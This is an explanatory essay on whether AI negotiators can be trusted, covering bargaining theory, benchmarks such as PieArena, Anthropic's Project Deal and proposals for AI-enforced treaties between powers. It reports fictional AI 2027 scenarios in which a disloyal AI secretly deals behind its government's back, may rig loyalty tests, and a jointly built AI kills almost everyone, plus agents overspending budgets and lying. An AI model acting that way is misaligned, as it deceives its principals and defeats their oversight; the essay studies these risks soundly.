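# Can AI negotiators be trusted in high-stakes bargaining?

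## How bargaining works, and what an AI negotiator does

In a negotiation, parties who want different things look for an agreement that each prefers to having none. The parties may be a shopper and a stallholder, a firm and its supplier, or two governments. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni uses "bargaining" for any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, from litigation to diplomacy. An AI negotiator is an AI system that makes, answers or proposes offers, either for one side or as a go-between. The person, firm or state it negotiates for is its client (economists say "principal"), and the other side is the counterpart.

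Businesses already use such systems. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports that Walmart runs an autonomous platform that negotiates more supplier contracts than its human buyers could handle one by one. Whether an AI should negotiate a ceasefire is a much harder question, but the basic concepts are the same, and a simple sale can introduce them.

### A floor, a ceiling and the room between them

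Suppose the seller of a used machine will take no less than 60 and the buyer will pay up to 100. These limits are their reservation prices, the worst price each would accept. Any price between them leaves both better off than no deal, so this range is called the zone of possible agreement. Its width is the surplus, the value a deal creates compared with no deal. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, write the surplus as b − s, the buyer's limit minus the seller's, which is 40 here. At a price of 70, the buyer gains 30 and the seller 10, while at 90 the buyer gains 10 and the seller 30.

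If the seller's floor were 110, the zone would be empty and the right result would be no deal. An agent that closed a deal anyway would harm at least one side's client. Because each side's limit is normally private, neither can tell at the start whether any price would be acceptable to both.

Each party's reservation price comes from its outside option, which is what it gets if no deal is made. The seller wants at least 60 because keeping the machine in use is worth 60. Negotiation teachers call the best such option the BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", a term that Roger Fisher, William Ury and Bruce Patton coined in their handbook *Getting to Yes*. In *BATNAs in Negotiation*, Sebenius (2017) corrects some common misreadings of the term. A BATNA can itself be a negotiated deal with somebody else. It can also be to say no and keep talking to the same counterpart,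 which is a good option if delay is bankrupting the other side. Everyone has a BATNA, even if it is as bad as going to jail.

Sebenius also quotes the merger lawyer Martin Lipton, who put the value of bringing in another bidder early at roughly 50 percent, and the value of greater bargaining skill at the end at 1 or 2 percent. This is one lawyer's guess about takeovers, but it is a reason not to expect too much from a more skilled negotiator, because the parties' alternatives may determine much of the price before anyone makes an offer.

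Skill matters more when the deal covers more than price. Suppose the figures so far assumed delivery in a month, and that delivery within a week would cost the seller 5 more and be worth 25 more to the buyer. Fast delivery would then raise the seller's floor to 65, the buyer's ceiling to 125, and the surplus from 40 to 60. If the seller agreed to deliver within a week and the buyer agreed to pay 95, each would gain 30, compared with 20 each from slow delivery at 80.

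Negotiators create value by finding trades that leave both sides better off, and claim value by moving the price in their favor within the range both sides would accept. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which language models bargain over business-school cases, measures the two separately. The "total pie" is the sum of both sides' gains over their outside options, and the "pie share" is the fraction that one side takes. People often miss some of the possible gains. At the end of a negotiation course, 23 pairs of MBA students negotiated a job offer with several issues and reached on average 87 percent of the largest possible total pie.

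Negotiators miss such trades partly because looking for them is risky. A buyer who admits that fast delivery is worth 25 more to them tells the seller how much more to charge. If the seller then charges 115 for fast delivery, the surplus is still 60, but the buyer keeps only 10 of it, less than from the slow deal at 80. In *Integrative Negotiation*, Chang, Hwang and Krasa (2024) model this as two stages, in which the sides first share priorities to enlarge the surplus and then bargain over it. They find that the two stages interact in complex ways.

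### Who gets how much

The zone of possible agreement leaves open where in it the price will fall. For years economists put that down to a vague "bargaining ability". Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, got a definite answer by assuming two rational bargainers of equal skill who know each other's preferences, and then listing conditions that their settlement should meet. No other available deal may be better for both. If their positions are mirror images, they gain equally. Removing options that they would not have chosen anyway changes nothing. The units in which each side's satisfaction is measured must not matter either. Only one rule meets all of these conditions, which is to pick the deal that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible:

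maximise (100 − p) × (p − 60), where p is the price

At a price of 70, the buyer gains 30 and the seller gains 10, so the product of their gains is 300. At 80, each gains 20 and the product reaches its maximum of 400. When the two sides can transfer money and each values every extra unit of it equally, Nash's rule always gives them the same profit.

Without money, the rule gives odder results. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter small possessions. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat and receives a pen, a toy and a knife, for a gain of 12 on Bill's scale and 5 on Jack's. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, but Jack gets it as compensation because handing it over raises the product of their gains from 56 (14 × 4) to 60 (12 × 5).

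Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four conditions leads to a different unique solution. Both solutions give 80 in a case as symmetrical as the machine sale, but they can differ in lopsided cases. So an AI that proposes "the fair deal" is applying a standard of fairness that somebody chose.

Nash left out the haggling. Ariel Rubinstein's model of 1982 puts it in, and Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, explain how it works. The seller names a price. The buyer accepts, or refuses and names another price one round later, and so on with no fixed end. Delay hurts: a gain that arrives one round later is worth only a fraction δ of the same gain now, and the more patient the party, the closer δ is to 1. Each side therefore offers the other just what the other could get by refusing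 and waiting for its own turn. If the seller opens, that logic gives

seller's share of the surplus = (1 − δ of buyer) / (1 − δ of seller × δ of buyer)

With both discount factors at 0.9, the seller takes about 53 percent of the 40, for a price of about 81. If the buyer is less patient, at 0.8, the price rises to nearly 89. When offers follow one another very quickly, the advantage of going first disappears and the split depends only on relative patience. Equal patience then gives a price of 80, and a buyer who discounts the future at twice the seller's rate pays about 87. In the model, the buyer accepts the first offer. In real bazaars people haggle, in large part because of what they don't know about each other.

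Patience can matter even more than this. If each round costs each party a fixed sum, rather than a fraction of the surplus, the side with the lower cost takes the whole surplus when it makes the first offer, and nearly all of it when the other side does. Evidence from actual markets shows a less extreme effect in the same direction. Bergemann and colleagues cite a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations in which more patient buyers got lower prices, and another in which software agents trained on eBay data did better than people partly by bargaining longer. AI negotiators won't always win by waiting, because delay can be expensive for the client even when running the software for another round costs almost nothing. A buyer whose factory stands idle until a machine arrives loses money while the agent bargains.

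Outside options move the price too, though not always. Suppose a rival buyer offers the seller 75. In the alternating-offers game nothing changes, because 80 is better than 75 and a threat to leave for less is empty. If the rival offers 90, the first buyer has to match it. With patient parties and quick offers,

price = the larger of 80 and the rival's offer

Economists call this the outside option principle. It depends on seemingly minor details, such as when a party can quit. Binmore and colleagues assume that a party can quit only after hearing and refusing an offer. If a party can quit right after the counterpart refuses its own offer, as in quick deals over the telephone, then saying "this is my final offer" may or may not work, and the theory no longer predicts a single price. Markets where agents exchange offers in seconds may work more like these telephone deals.

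Putting the rival's 75 into Nash's formula as the seller's new fallback gives a different answer, 87.50. Which answer is right depends on what pushes the parties to settle. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, showed that alternating offers approach Nash's solution whether the pressure comes from impatience or from the risk that talks break down. The 75 counts in full if the pressure is the risk of a breakdown that would leave the seller with 75, but not at all if it is only impatience. Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, offers the intuition that the risk of breakdown favours even splits because whoever has the bigger share loses more if talks collapse, and so has less reason to be tough.

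The principle weakens further when the rival is another bargainer rather than a fixed offer. In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea (2025) let a seller choose each round which of two buyers to approach. In the machine example, very patient, rational parties can then settle on any price from 80 to 100, sometimes after costly delay, even when everyone's values are known. To restore the principle, Abreu and Manea have to rule out certain patterns of behaviour, such as a seller approaching one buyer in the hope that the talks will fail.

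All of these results assume that nobody can bind themselves in advance. A buyer who could prove that they would never pay more than 65 would leave the seller to choose between selling at 65 and not selling. People can rarely make such a commitment convincing. DiGiovanni thinks advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans cannot, which would change who gets what even if the AIs were no better at talking than humans.

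### Four jobs for an AI

An *adviser* works out what the counterpart might accept, suggests offers and leaves the decision to a person, so a bad suggestion does little damage if someone catches it. In one high-stakes example, *Machine Learning Meets War Termination*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, uses AI to explore peace scenarios for Ukraine.

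A *representative* makes and accepts offers in the client's name, within a mandate. The mandate is the set of instructions and limits that determine how far the representative may bind the client, such as "Buy the machine for up to 100, delivered within a month." Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gave representatives unusually wide discretion. For a week, the company's Claude models traded personal belongings on behalf of 69 of its employees, each with a budget of $100. After an interview of under ten minutes, the agents traded without coming back for approval. There were four markets, and employees carried out the deals from only one, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One employee ended up with a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Anthropic says it does not think people should deploy agents this way in the real world.

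A *mediator* carries information between the sides and proposes terms but cannot impose them. If the seller privately reports a minimum price of 60 and the buyer a maximum of 100, the mediator can tell them that a deal is possible and suggest a price. If the seller's minimum is 110 and the buyer's maximum is 100, it can save them time by telling them that no price would suit both. It might also spot the delivery trade that neither side dared to raise. This all assumes that both sides tell it the truth.

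The *enforcer* detects and punishes cheating after an agreement is signed. Within a country, the state does this. *Freeing Thucydides*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that no global institution has ever done it for rival powers, because none has had both their trust and enough force to bind them. The essay, which its author labels speculative, suggests that rivals could use AIs to negotiate an agreement to give up hard power, and that AIs could then hold everyone to it.

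Only the representative and the mediator are AI negotiators in the strict sense, but the jobs can overlap, and it matters a great deal which one the AI is doing. A client can ignore an adviser, and either side can turn down a mediator's proposal, but nobody can walk away from an enforcer that works, because enforcers are meant to be binding.

### Whose trust, and in what

The buyer has to trust its own agent to keep the 100 secret, stay within its mandate and push for a good price rather than an easy agreement. Clients may not be good judges of whether an agent does this. Anthropic secretly varied which model represented people in some of the Project Deal markets, and those with the weaker model got worse prices. Yet participants gave both models' deals almost the same fairness rating, 4.06 for the weaker model and 4.05 for the stronger, on a seven-point scale where 4 is even-handed.

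The counterpart has to trust the agent's word. If the buyer's agent mentions another machine on sale for 70, the seller has to judge whether that machine exists. Zhu and colleagues report lie rates, as assessed by a judge, ranging from single or low double digits for xAI's models to about 40 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The counterpart's trust can conflict with the client's, because a successful bluff may be just what the client wanted but also gives the counterpart good reason to believe nothing the agent says next time.

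When an AI acts as a mediator or an enforcer, both sides have to trust it. Each must believe that it does not favour the other, leak secrets or contain anything the other side planted. *Freeing Thucydides* argues that absolute trust is unnecessary, since the agreement only has to be better than the alternative. That seems right, but if the alternative is war, the parties might reasonably accept an AI they still have good reason to fear.

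### What makes bargaining high-stakes

A large sum of money does not by itself make bargaining high-stakes. Walmart's supplier contracts may be worth a great deal in total, but there are many of them, suppliers come back to negotiate again, and courts can enforce the terms. An agent that blunders in one contract out of a hundred might still be worth using. If the same agent negotiated a single peace treaty, it would have a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing a disaster, with no later rounds to make up for it.

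Mistakes in bargaining between governments can also be harder to undo. The man with two snowboards can sell one, but a government that has dismantled its missiles or handed over a province may never be able to reverse the loss. No court will make the other side keep its half of the bargain, and each side expects the other to cheat if it would gain by cheating.

For two states in a dispute, the outside option may be war. If fighting would leave them worse off by a combined 40, a settlement that matched the expected result of the fighting would save that 40 for them to share. *Freeing Thucydides* cites the political scientist James Fearon for the claim that there are almost always agreements both sides would prefer to war. According to the essay, wars happen anyway because states hide or misrepresent what they know, and because they face commitment problems, in which a deal good for both fails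 because one side will later gain by breaking it and nothing can stop it.

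## Three views of AI negotiators

Some people expect AIs to become the best negotiators and to settle disputes that humans cannot. Others would let an AI agent negotiate routine purchases but not handle anything where a mistake would be serious. A third group doubts that skill matters much in the worst disputes, because those persist for reasons that no negotiator can remove. These views conflict less than they seem to. The most optimistic people and those who doubt the value of skill even start from the same theory of why wars happen.

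### AIs could settle disputes that people cannot

The modest form of this claim starts from what people do badly in negotiations, such as keeping track of many issues. The machine sale had two issues, price and delivery date, but a contract with ten issues and three options for each has 59,049 possible versions, far more than two people can compare in an afternoon. *The Power of AI to Shape Negotiations*, an article by a negotiation scholar in the business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge, argues that too many issues overwhelm people and limit how much value they create, whereas an AI could look for trade-offs across all of them at once.

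People also lose their discipline. The article counts tit-for-tat among the best practices in negotiation. A negotiator using it starts out cooperative, answers a hostile move with another, and returns to cooperation as soon as the counterpart does. Fear stops people from opening generously, and resentment stops them from forgiving. The article predicts that an AI will find this easier because it feels neither, and that it will be harder to bully or manipulate.

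The article also suggests that an AI mediator could serve as a "black box" for both sides' secrets. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* makes a similar case for secure AI intermediaries, which would let people bargain over information that is now too sensitive to disclose in a negotiation.

Other disputes go unsettled because negotiating is too expensive. Suppose a bar disturbs 200 households at night. Each household would pay up to 3 a night for quiet, and closing at midnight would cost the bar 400 a night. If every household paid 2.50, the bar would receive 500 and everyone would gain. But nobody will negotiate with 200 households over such small sums. The deal might happen if each household had an AI agent that knew its preferences and worked for next to nothing.

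Transaction costs, an idea economists associate with Ronald Coase, are the costs of finding a partner, agreeing terms and enforcing them. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, writes that AI is collapsing these costs, and imagines agents as "faithful representatives" that negotiate and verify for us. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on the economics of AI agents, treats them as market participants that can search, bargain and buy directly. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, bases a hopeful vision of society on the idea. He leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity.

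### The argument of *Freeing Thucydides*

The boldest version of the claim concerns great powers. *Freeing Thucydides*, posted in 2026, credits its central idea to Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher. The title refers to the "Thucydides trap", in which a rising state threatens to overtake a dominant one. The rising state can promise to behave well once it is stronger, but it cannot guarantee that it will keep the promise, so the dominant state may prefer to fight while it still has a chance of winning.

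The argument starts from the fact that war is wasteful, so even a state that is almost certain to win has a reason to settle. Arms races are wasteful too, since two rivals that both disarmed could spend the money on something else. States can also make a deal when their goals are directly opposed. If two states want something that only one can have, they can avoid losing their armies by drawing lots, with the odds weighted by strength. A state with a 70 percent chance of winning a war would get a 70 percent chance of winning the draw.

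States rarely make such deals, because they have no enforcer to punish cheating and no safe way to share secrets. Groups of states have occasionally built an enforcer, but their members were not rival great powers. The American states handed control of military force to a federal government, and the members of the European Union gave up some sovereignty in exchange for enforced cooperation.

The author thinks an AI enforcer in control of weapons could come with strong guarantees that it would follow a fixed set of rules indefinitely, which no human institution can offer. Rival AIs could create a shared enforcer by jointly training a successor. They could inspect each other's weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, or put the weights in joint custody. Governments have no comparable way to inspect each other.

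A leader would still have to accept the result, but the essay argues that leaders will by then rely on AIs anyway. As armies and economies become automated, the AIs that a leader already trusts to run critical functions will also negotiate the deal, explain why it beats the alternative, and perhaps enforce it. The powers also wouldn't have to settle everything at once. The author expects small agreements to lead to larger ones, possibly very fast.

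*Freeing Thucydides* raises several doubts about its own argument. A government might forbid its AIs to bargain, but the ban would have to bind its leaders too, since they could otherwise negotiate in person or use another AI. More worryingly, inspecting a model's weights doesn't by itself reveal how the model will behave. One side could subtly sabotage the jointly trained successor, and every tool for checking it would need checking as well. The author replies that verification only has to be good enough, not perfect, and that people have made treaties work with much cruder tools. The author therefore guesses, without confidence, that sufficiently powerful AIs could construct such deals.

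The author doesn't know when this might become possible. "A billion saintly human-level AIs" might be enough, or building trust might take so long that one power wins outright first. Even a successful settlement could be bad, because it would serve whoever holds power when it is made. Leaders whose AIs were loyal to them personally, rather than to their countries, could divide everything among themselves and make the arrangement permanent.

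Readers of the essay drew opposite conclusions from it. One welcomed deal-making as one of the most likely ways for humans to get most of what they want, because deliberate agreements would replace blind competition as the main force shaping the future. Another objected to how the essay treats rising stakes. The author concedes that rapid change makes promises less credible, but adds that it also increases the pressure to negotiate. The reader pointed out that the same pressure could lead a power that cannot bear the risk of losing everything to attack before anyone else can win. The essay would therefore need to show that AI improves coordination faster than it increases the danger of one side taking everything, but it estimates neither effect.

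Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes how, if nobody makes a deal in time, one major power might eventually pull ahead, when it would be too late to negotiate and the losers would get nothing. That prospect gives a weaker power reason to seek a treaty early, but also reason to attack early.

### A treaty between machines

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, gives the most detailed picture of AIs making a treaty. In it, an American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese one, DeepCent, race to build superhuman AI. In both endings, the United States and China sign a deal that their AIs designed.

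In the more hopeful ending, human diplomats first try to negotiate a slowdown. By December 2027, both countries have been developing the technology to monitor one, and China wants a slowdown badly enough to consider war. The talks fail because neither government wants to be seen giving in and neither is convinced that monitoring can guarantee the other's honesty.

By the summer of 2028, AIs are steering both delegations. The Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, secretly cares nothing for China. Without its government's knowledge, it offers a deal to its American counterpart, Safer-4, which is loyal to its overseers. The two AIs divide the resources of outer space according to each side's strength, more by calculation than by haggling. Safer-4 gets most of them, and DeepCent-2 lets Safer-4 do more or less what it likes with Earth.

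Neither AI trusts the other, so they need a way to enforce their deal. They draft a public peace treaty as a decoy, which gives both countries practically everything they want. They also design a new AI, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to uphold the terms, including the secret ones. It runs on new chips that can run nothing else. The two countries replace their old chips gradually, at the same pace, so that neither can gain by backing out halfway. They don't have to find every old chip, because once a large majority of chips run Consensus-1, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to win a civil war against its own machines. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy.

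In the darker ending, neither AI is loyal. After an enormous arms build-up, the two countries agree in 2029 to replace their AIs with a new AI, Consensus-1, that will supposedly want both nations to flourish. But the old AIs have built it to serve their own goals, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

The scenario shows what some careful forecasters think a treaty between distrustful powers would require, though it is not evidence that any of this will happen. Eloquence is a very small part of what they think is needed. The AIs succeed where the diplomats failed largely because they can build a machine that enforces the treaty. They are superb negotiators in both endings, and what happens to humanity depends on whom they are working for.

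*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, a follow-up from early 2026, describes bargaining among three AIs. Elara-3 is loyal to the United States, while Agent-4 and Deep-2 pursue their own goals. The two disloyal AIs would probably lose a war but could kill a great many people in the attempt. Elara-3 cares about those people, so war is a worse alternative for it, and the AI that people have most reason to trust is the easiest to pressure into concessions. Like the humans it represents, it would also rather accept a smaller share than risk losing everything. Deep-2 ends up with 50 percent of space, Agent-4 with 25 percent, and Elara-3 with 25 percent on behalf of the United States and its allies.

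The follow-up also takes enforcement more seriously. Making enough of the new chips takes nearly a year. Until then, the parties have to shut down roughly 90 percent of the world's AI computing power and hope that less than 5 percent remains hidden.

### Fit for routine deals, but not for high stakes

Jiaxin Pei, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford who studies bargaining between AI agents, has a much lower opinion of AI negotiators. In Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), he says that agents "are not that trustworthy in a lot of high-stakes tasks". On whether he would let one negotiate his next car purchase, he says "Not at all." He advises shoppers to search for information with agents but make the decisions themselves.

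Pei had run experiments in which agents sometimes overspent their clients' budgets and weaker agents lost money to stronger ones. He was speaking in June 2025, about models that newer ones have since surpassed, and he limited his advice to the present. But his example of a high-stakes negotiation was buying a car, and someone who thinks an agent unfit for that is very unlikely to trust it to negotiate an arms treaty.

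Despite the hopes described above, the scholar writing for INSEAD Knowledge reports that companies automate only small, repetitive negotiations with few issues. They do this partly to limit the damage when an agent makes a mistake, and partly because larger deals depend on things nobody has managed to automate, such as building trust. In a delicate negotiation, people sometimes break a deadlock by telling the other side something in confidence. An AI in the conversation may record what they said, and somebody may use it later.

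A counterpart can also study an agent until it finds a pattern to exploit. Some agents end talks over an insult or an imagined breach of ethics. And if an agent signs a ruinous contract, it isn't clear whether the company can blame the software and refuse to honor the deal. Leaving the final decision to a person would reduce some of these risks but make negotiations slower. The author thinks most of the problems will shrink as the technology improves, so they are a reason to delay delegating rather than to rule it out.

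Horst Eidenmüller, a professor of commercial law at Oxford, raises a different worry, which would remain even if the agents worked perfectly. *Game Over* (Eidenmüller, 2024) compares ordinary haggling to hide-and-seek in dense fog, because each side knows so little about the other. He argues that AI will help each side learn more, by inferring what people want from how they behave and quickly checking their claims about rival offers against public information. He also predicts that bargaining will become much cheaper.

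If both sides could see the whole zone of possible agreement, they might split the surplus evenly. An even split is a focal point, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for a solution that stands out so clearly that both sides expect to settle on it. In the machine sale, they would quickly agree on 80.

Eidenmüller doubts that bargaining will end up like this, because AI won't reduce uncertainty equally for everyone. A large firm can spread the cost of specialised software over thousands of negotiations, train it on its own records and hire people to run it. Its customers and small suppliers will make do with a free chatbot. A buyer that works out the seller's minimum of 60 without revealing its own maximum can offer 61 and keep nearly the whole surplus. Software will help it choose its opening offer and the size of each concession, without the mistakes people make.

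Full transparency wouldn't solve the problem either, because the stronger party can still move the zone. If the buyer's software finds an equally good machine for 80, the buyer will no longer pay 100 for the first one. The zone shrinks to between 60 and 80, and an even split now gives a price of 70, so the seller loses 10 despite having done nothing wrong. Eidenmüller expects large firms to automate this search for alternatives and then make take-it-or-leave-it offers. He writes that bargaining will be like a chess endgame against the world's best engine for everyone else, who can choose only how to be checkmated.

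His main example is a trial that Walmart's international division began in 2022. A chatbot from the firm Pactum renegotiated 89 of Walmart's more than 100,000 supplier contracts. It asked for early-payment discounts or more time to pay. In return, it offered a notice period of 30, 60 or 90 days to suppliers whom Walmart could otherwise drop without warning. It reached agreement with 64 percent of participating suppliers, saved an average of 1.5 percent on the spending under negotiation, and extended payment terms to an average of 35 days.

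Trades like these can benefit both sides, since a notice period may be worth more to a small supplier than it costs Walmart. But the supplier could only choose from options Walmart had written. This arrangement fits Eidenmüller's view that full automation is most worthwhile when a large company holds many similar and fairly simple negotiations. It supports his darker forecast less well, because a saving of 1.5 percent is not a decisive win. The forecast also assumes that ordinary people won't have access to the best tools, which might not be true if anyone can rent a general-purpose model that bargains just as well. His point about market power is harder to dispute, because a supplier with one big customer has poor alternatives if talks fail, however capable its agent is.

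### Why skill may not be the obstacle

Cheap, capable agents might not even quieten the bar. Each household knows that its own contribution of 3 will hardly affect the result, so it may tell its agent to report that the noise is no bother and let the neighbours pay. If 80 of the 200 households do so, the other 120 will offer at most 360, less than the 400 that the bar would lose, and the noise will go on. Bargaining can fail in this way even when the agents make no mistakes and negotiating takes no effort, because their clients still have reasons to mislead one another.

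Political scientists have long made this sort of argument about war. Robert Powell built on Fearon's explanation of war, particularly the part about commitment problems. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) applies the reasoning to AI. Its example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both kept quiet. Both already know everything about the situation, so better understanding or communication would not change the outcome, because they have no way to make a binding promise.

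*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) concludes that intelligence does not automatically bring good bargaining. Humans are clever enough to run a complex civilisation, yet they have fought wars throughout their history. The work treats good bargaining as a skill distinct from general competence, so an AI that excels at science or strategy might still be poor at avoiding conflict.

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, examine this possibility for AGIs, AIs with general abilities at or above the human level. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton assumes that the AIs are rational, meaning that each picks the action it expects to serve its goals best. He calls a conflict costly if there was another outcome that all the participants would have preferred. He lists the ways rational AIs could end up in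 a costly conflict, and believes his list is complete except for a few implausible cases.

An AI may fight because it doesn't know how strong or determined its rival is. If the rival will probably give in, attacking can be worth the risk, even though it sometimes fails. The two sides could settle peacefully if each proved its strength, but a side may be unable or afraid to do so. For example, its only proof might be a secret weapon that the rival could learn to defeat once it was revealed. Clifton suggests that AIs could solve this problem by having copies of themselves inspect one another and report only what the bargain required. Alternatively, an AI could reveal the secret only after the rival had made a binding commitment not to exploit it.

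AIs may also fight because they cannot commit to peace. Clifton argues that a weighted lottery can replace a war only if somebody can enforce the result. Suppose two countries agree to toss a coin for a holy site that they cannot divide. Without enforcement, the loser has no reason to hand over the site rather than fight for it.

Strong powers of commitment can also prevent deals that would benefit both sides. If the seller of the machine irrevocably refuses to go below 85 and the buyer irrevocably refuses to go above 75, there can be no sale, even though any price between 60 and 100 would have left both better off. If two armed powers have each bound themselves to punish a refusal, the result could be war. This can happen without either side being foolish, because each has to guess what the other will commit to, and a firm demand can be the best choice given the odds. More credible promises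 cannot fix this, because the deadlock comes from both sides being bound.

Clifton takes seriously the possibility that AIs will be much better than humans at proving their intentions and keeping to them. Two AIs might, for example, build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty, much as in *AI 2027*. But he gives several reasons why this may not be enough. Early AGIs might become able to start a devastating conflict before they can design successors or examine a rival's inner workings. An AI that stopped to make itself more transparent might fall fatally behind one that didn't. And finding out how willing a very complex system is to fight might require simulations that use a lot of computing power, or might be impossible.

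Partial progress could make things worse. An AI that becomes somewhat better at binding itself can make more convincing threats, so it may make them more often. Some of those threats will fail, and the AI will then have to carry them out.

All this assumes that the AIs dislike conflict. A purely spiteful agent, which wants its rival to lose as much as possible, would have no such reason to settle. *Freeing Thucydides* dismisses this case as fairly contrived, and Clifton agrees that the extreme version is unlikely. But even mild spite would make war more likely. Suppose two states could save a combined 40 by not fighting, but each got satisfaction worth 15 from the other's losses. They would have only 10 left to bargain over, and a small misjudgement could lead to war. Training might produce such preferences by accident if developers select the agents that score highest relative to their opponents,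 because this rewards an agent for hurting an opponent even when doing so lowers its own score.

Clifton suggests that some measures could help. AIs could agree in advance on a fallback procedure for cases in which their commitments clash. Developers could also give an AI a "surrogate goal", which would make it respond to a threat to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds, as it would to a threat against what its overseers value. An extortionist could then make the harmless threat instead, and nobody would suffer if it were carried out. Choosing commitments wisely is a kind of skill, but a different one from charm, patience or quick arithmetic.

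Governments and firms may not want their AIs to be peacemakers. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) accepts that AIs could help end conflicts by searching more possible solutions, monitoring agreements or mediating. But the selfish motives behind a conflict also give each side a reason to adopt AI to beat the other, and conflicts between AIs could arise faster and on a larger scale. The paper compares AIs to adults, who may be able to stop children from fighting but still fight among themselves.

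*Freeing Thucydides* and Clifton thus largely agree about the problem, and even about the solution. They differ most on timing. *Freeing Thucydides* guesses that AIs will be able to inspect and bind one another well enough to reach a settlement, while Clifton fears that they may be able to wage a catastrophic war before then.

### What would settle the disagreement

The disagreement about skill is the easiest to test. The scholar at INSEAD Knowledge hopes models can handle a dozen issues and stay steady under pressure, but Pei found that they make mistakes in a simple purchase. The results may change with each generation of models.

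Loyalty is harder to observe. DeepCent-2 is a brilliant negotiator, but its client would have been better off with a mediocre one. An agent that exceeds its budget without telling its client fails that client less seriously, and clients may not notice either failure.

Eidenmüller expects software to expose bluffs, but also to carry out manipulative tactics more precisely than people can. Bargaining could become more truthful or less, depending on which effect is larger and who has the better software.

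Hidden information would remain a problem even if every agent were honest, because clients such as the bar's neighbours may have good reason to mislead their own agents. Much therefore depends on whether an AI can give people a reason to be candid, or can find out what they won't reveal.

A good agreement needs enforcement to last. The optimists' treaties all depend on an AI that would hold its makers to their word after they had changed their minds. If nobody can build such an AI, a better negotiator will produce better agreements, but the parties will still be able to break them.

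Finally, both sides would have to trust the AI itself. At a summit in *AI 2027*, the Americans say they can prove China's AI is disloyal if China lets them examine its weights. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse. The Americans then offer tests that China can run on its own computers, and the AI passes. But that AI has run security on those computers for some time, so the Americans wonder whether it rigged the result, and the talks stall.

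## How well language models bargain

To measure bargaining skill, an experimenter gives each side a secret reservation price, lets them talk, and measures how much of the surplus each side gets. Several teams ran tests like this in 2025 and 2026. In these tests, the best language models did about as well as trained business students, and better when price was the only issue, but fell short of the best possible play. Almost all of the models they tested now have successors, so the scores probably understate what AI can do today.

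### Against people

PieArena, which Zhu and colleagues adapted from exercises in an MBA negotiation course, comes closest to a direct contest. Two negotiators exchange messages for up to six rounds. Each has private instructions that assign a numerical value to every possible agreement and to walking away, so nobody has to judge afterwards whether a deal was good. The team began with 326 models and kept 13, dropping those that could not complete a negotiation properly or that signed deals in a case where no agreement could suit both sides.

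OpenAI's GPT-5 was the only model that negotiated against people. In the last lecture of the course, students tried to sell it a property, negotiating only over price. In the 68 negotiations that the team analysed, GPT-5 took 60.3 percent of the surplus on average. With the same share, a buyer in the machine sale would pay about 76 instead of the 80 that splits the surplus evenly. In half of the negotiations, GPT-5 had extra software that kept track of what the counterpart seemed to want and planned each round. With or without this software, it did significantly better than the students. However, GPT-5 was always the buyer, so part of the gap could have come from a case that favoured buyers rather than from skill.

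GPT-5 did less well in the other contest. For their final assignment, students who had just had a lesson on finding trades across issues negotiated a job offer with several issues, some as the recruiter and some as the candidate. GPT-5, this time always with the extra software, took 46.2 percent of the surplus and the students took 53.8 percent. With only 40 negotiations, the gap could easily be luck (p = 0.27), or it could be real but too small for that sample to confirm. GPT-5 was impressively competitive against opponents who had just been coached in the task, but the result doesn't establish that it was their equal.

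These contests measured which side got more. To measure how much value models create together, Zhu and colleagues had two copies of the same model negotiate the other job offer. Pairs of students had reached 87 percent of the largest possible surplus in that negotiation. GPT-5 reached 96 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 also did significantly better than the students. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4.1 reached about 80 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 75 percent, all significantly worse than the students. The extra software helped the weaker models most, raising Claude Opus 4.5 to 90 percent. With it, no model did significantly worse than the students.

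Some of the weaker models were bad at arithmetic. GPT-4.1 got its calculations right only 5 percent of the time, while GPT-5.2 never got one wrong. But arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, because Grok 3 was right only 15 percent of the time and still created about as much value as the students did.

An experiment with older models shows that people and models can earn the same amount by very different methods. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), groups of three traded coloured chips. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everybody, but each player had secret values for the other colours, between 10 cents and a dollar. If one player values a blue chip at 20 cents and another values it at 90, the first can trade it to the second for green chips, and they share a gain of 70 cents. Players took turns proposing swaps, with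 three proposals each, and the 216 human participants had a chance to keep their gains as real money.

Groups of GPT-4o agents, groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro agents, and groups of "Bayesian" agents then played the same games. The Bayesian agents ran a program written for this game. Each starts with a list of all the values the other players might have. Whenever someone accepts or refuses a swap, the agent crosses off the values that don't fit that choice, assuming that players accept any swap that leaves them better off. It then proposes the swap with the highest expected gain for itself.

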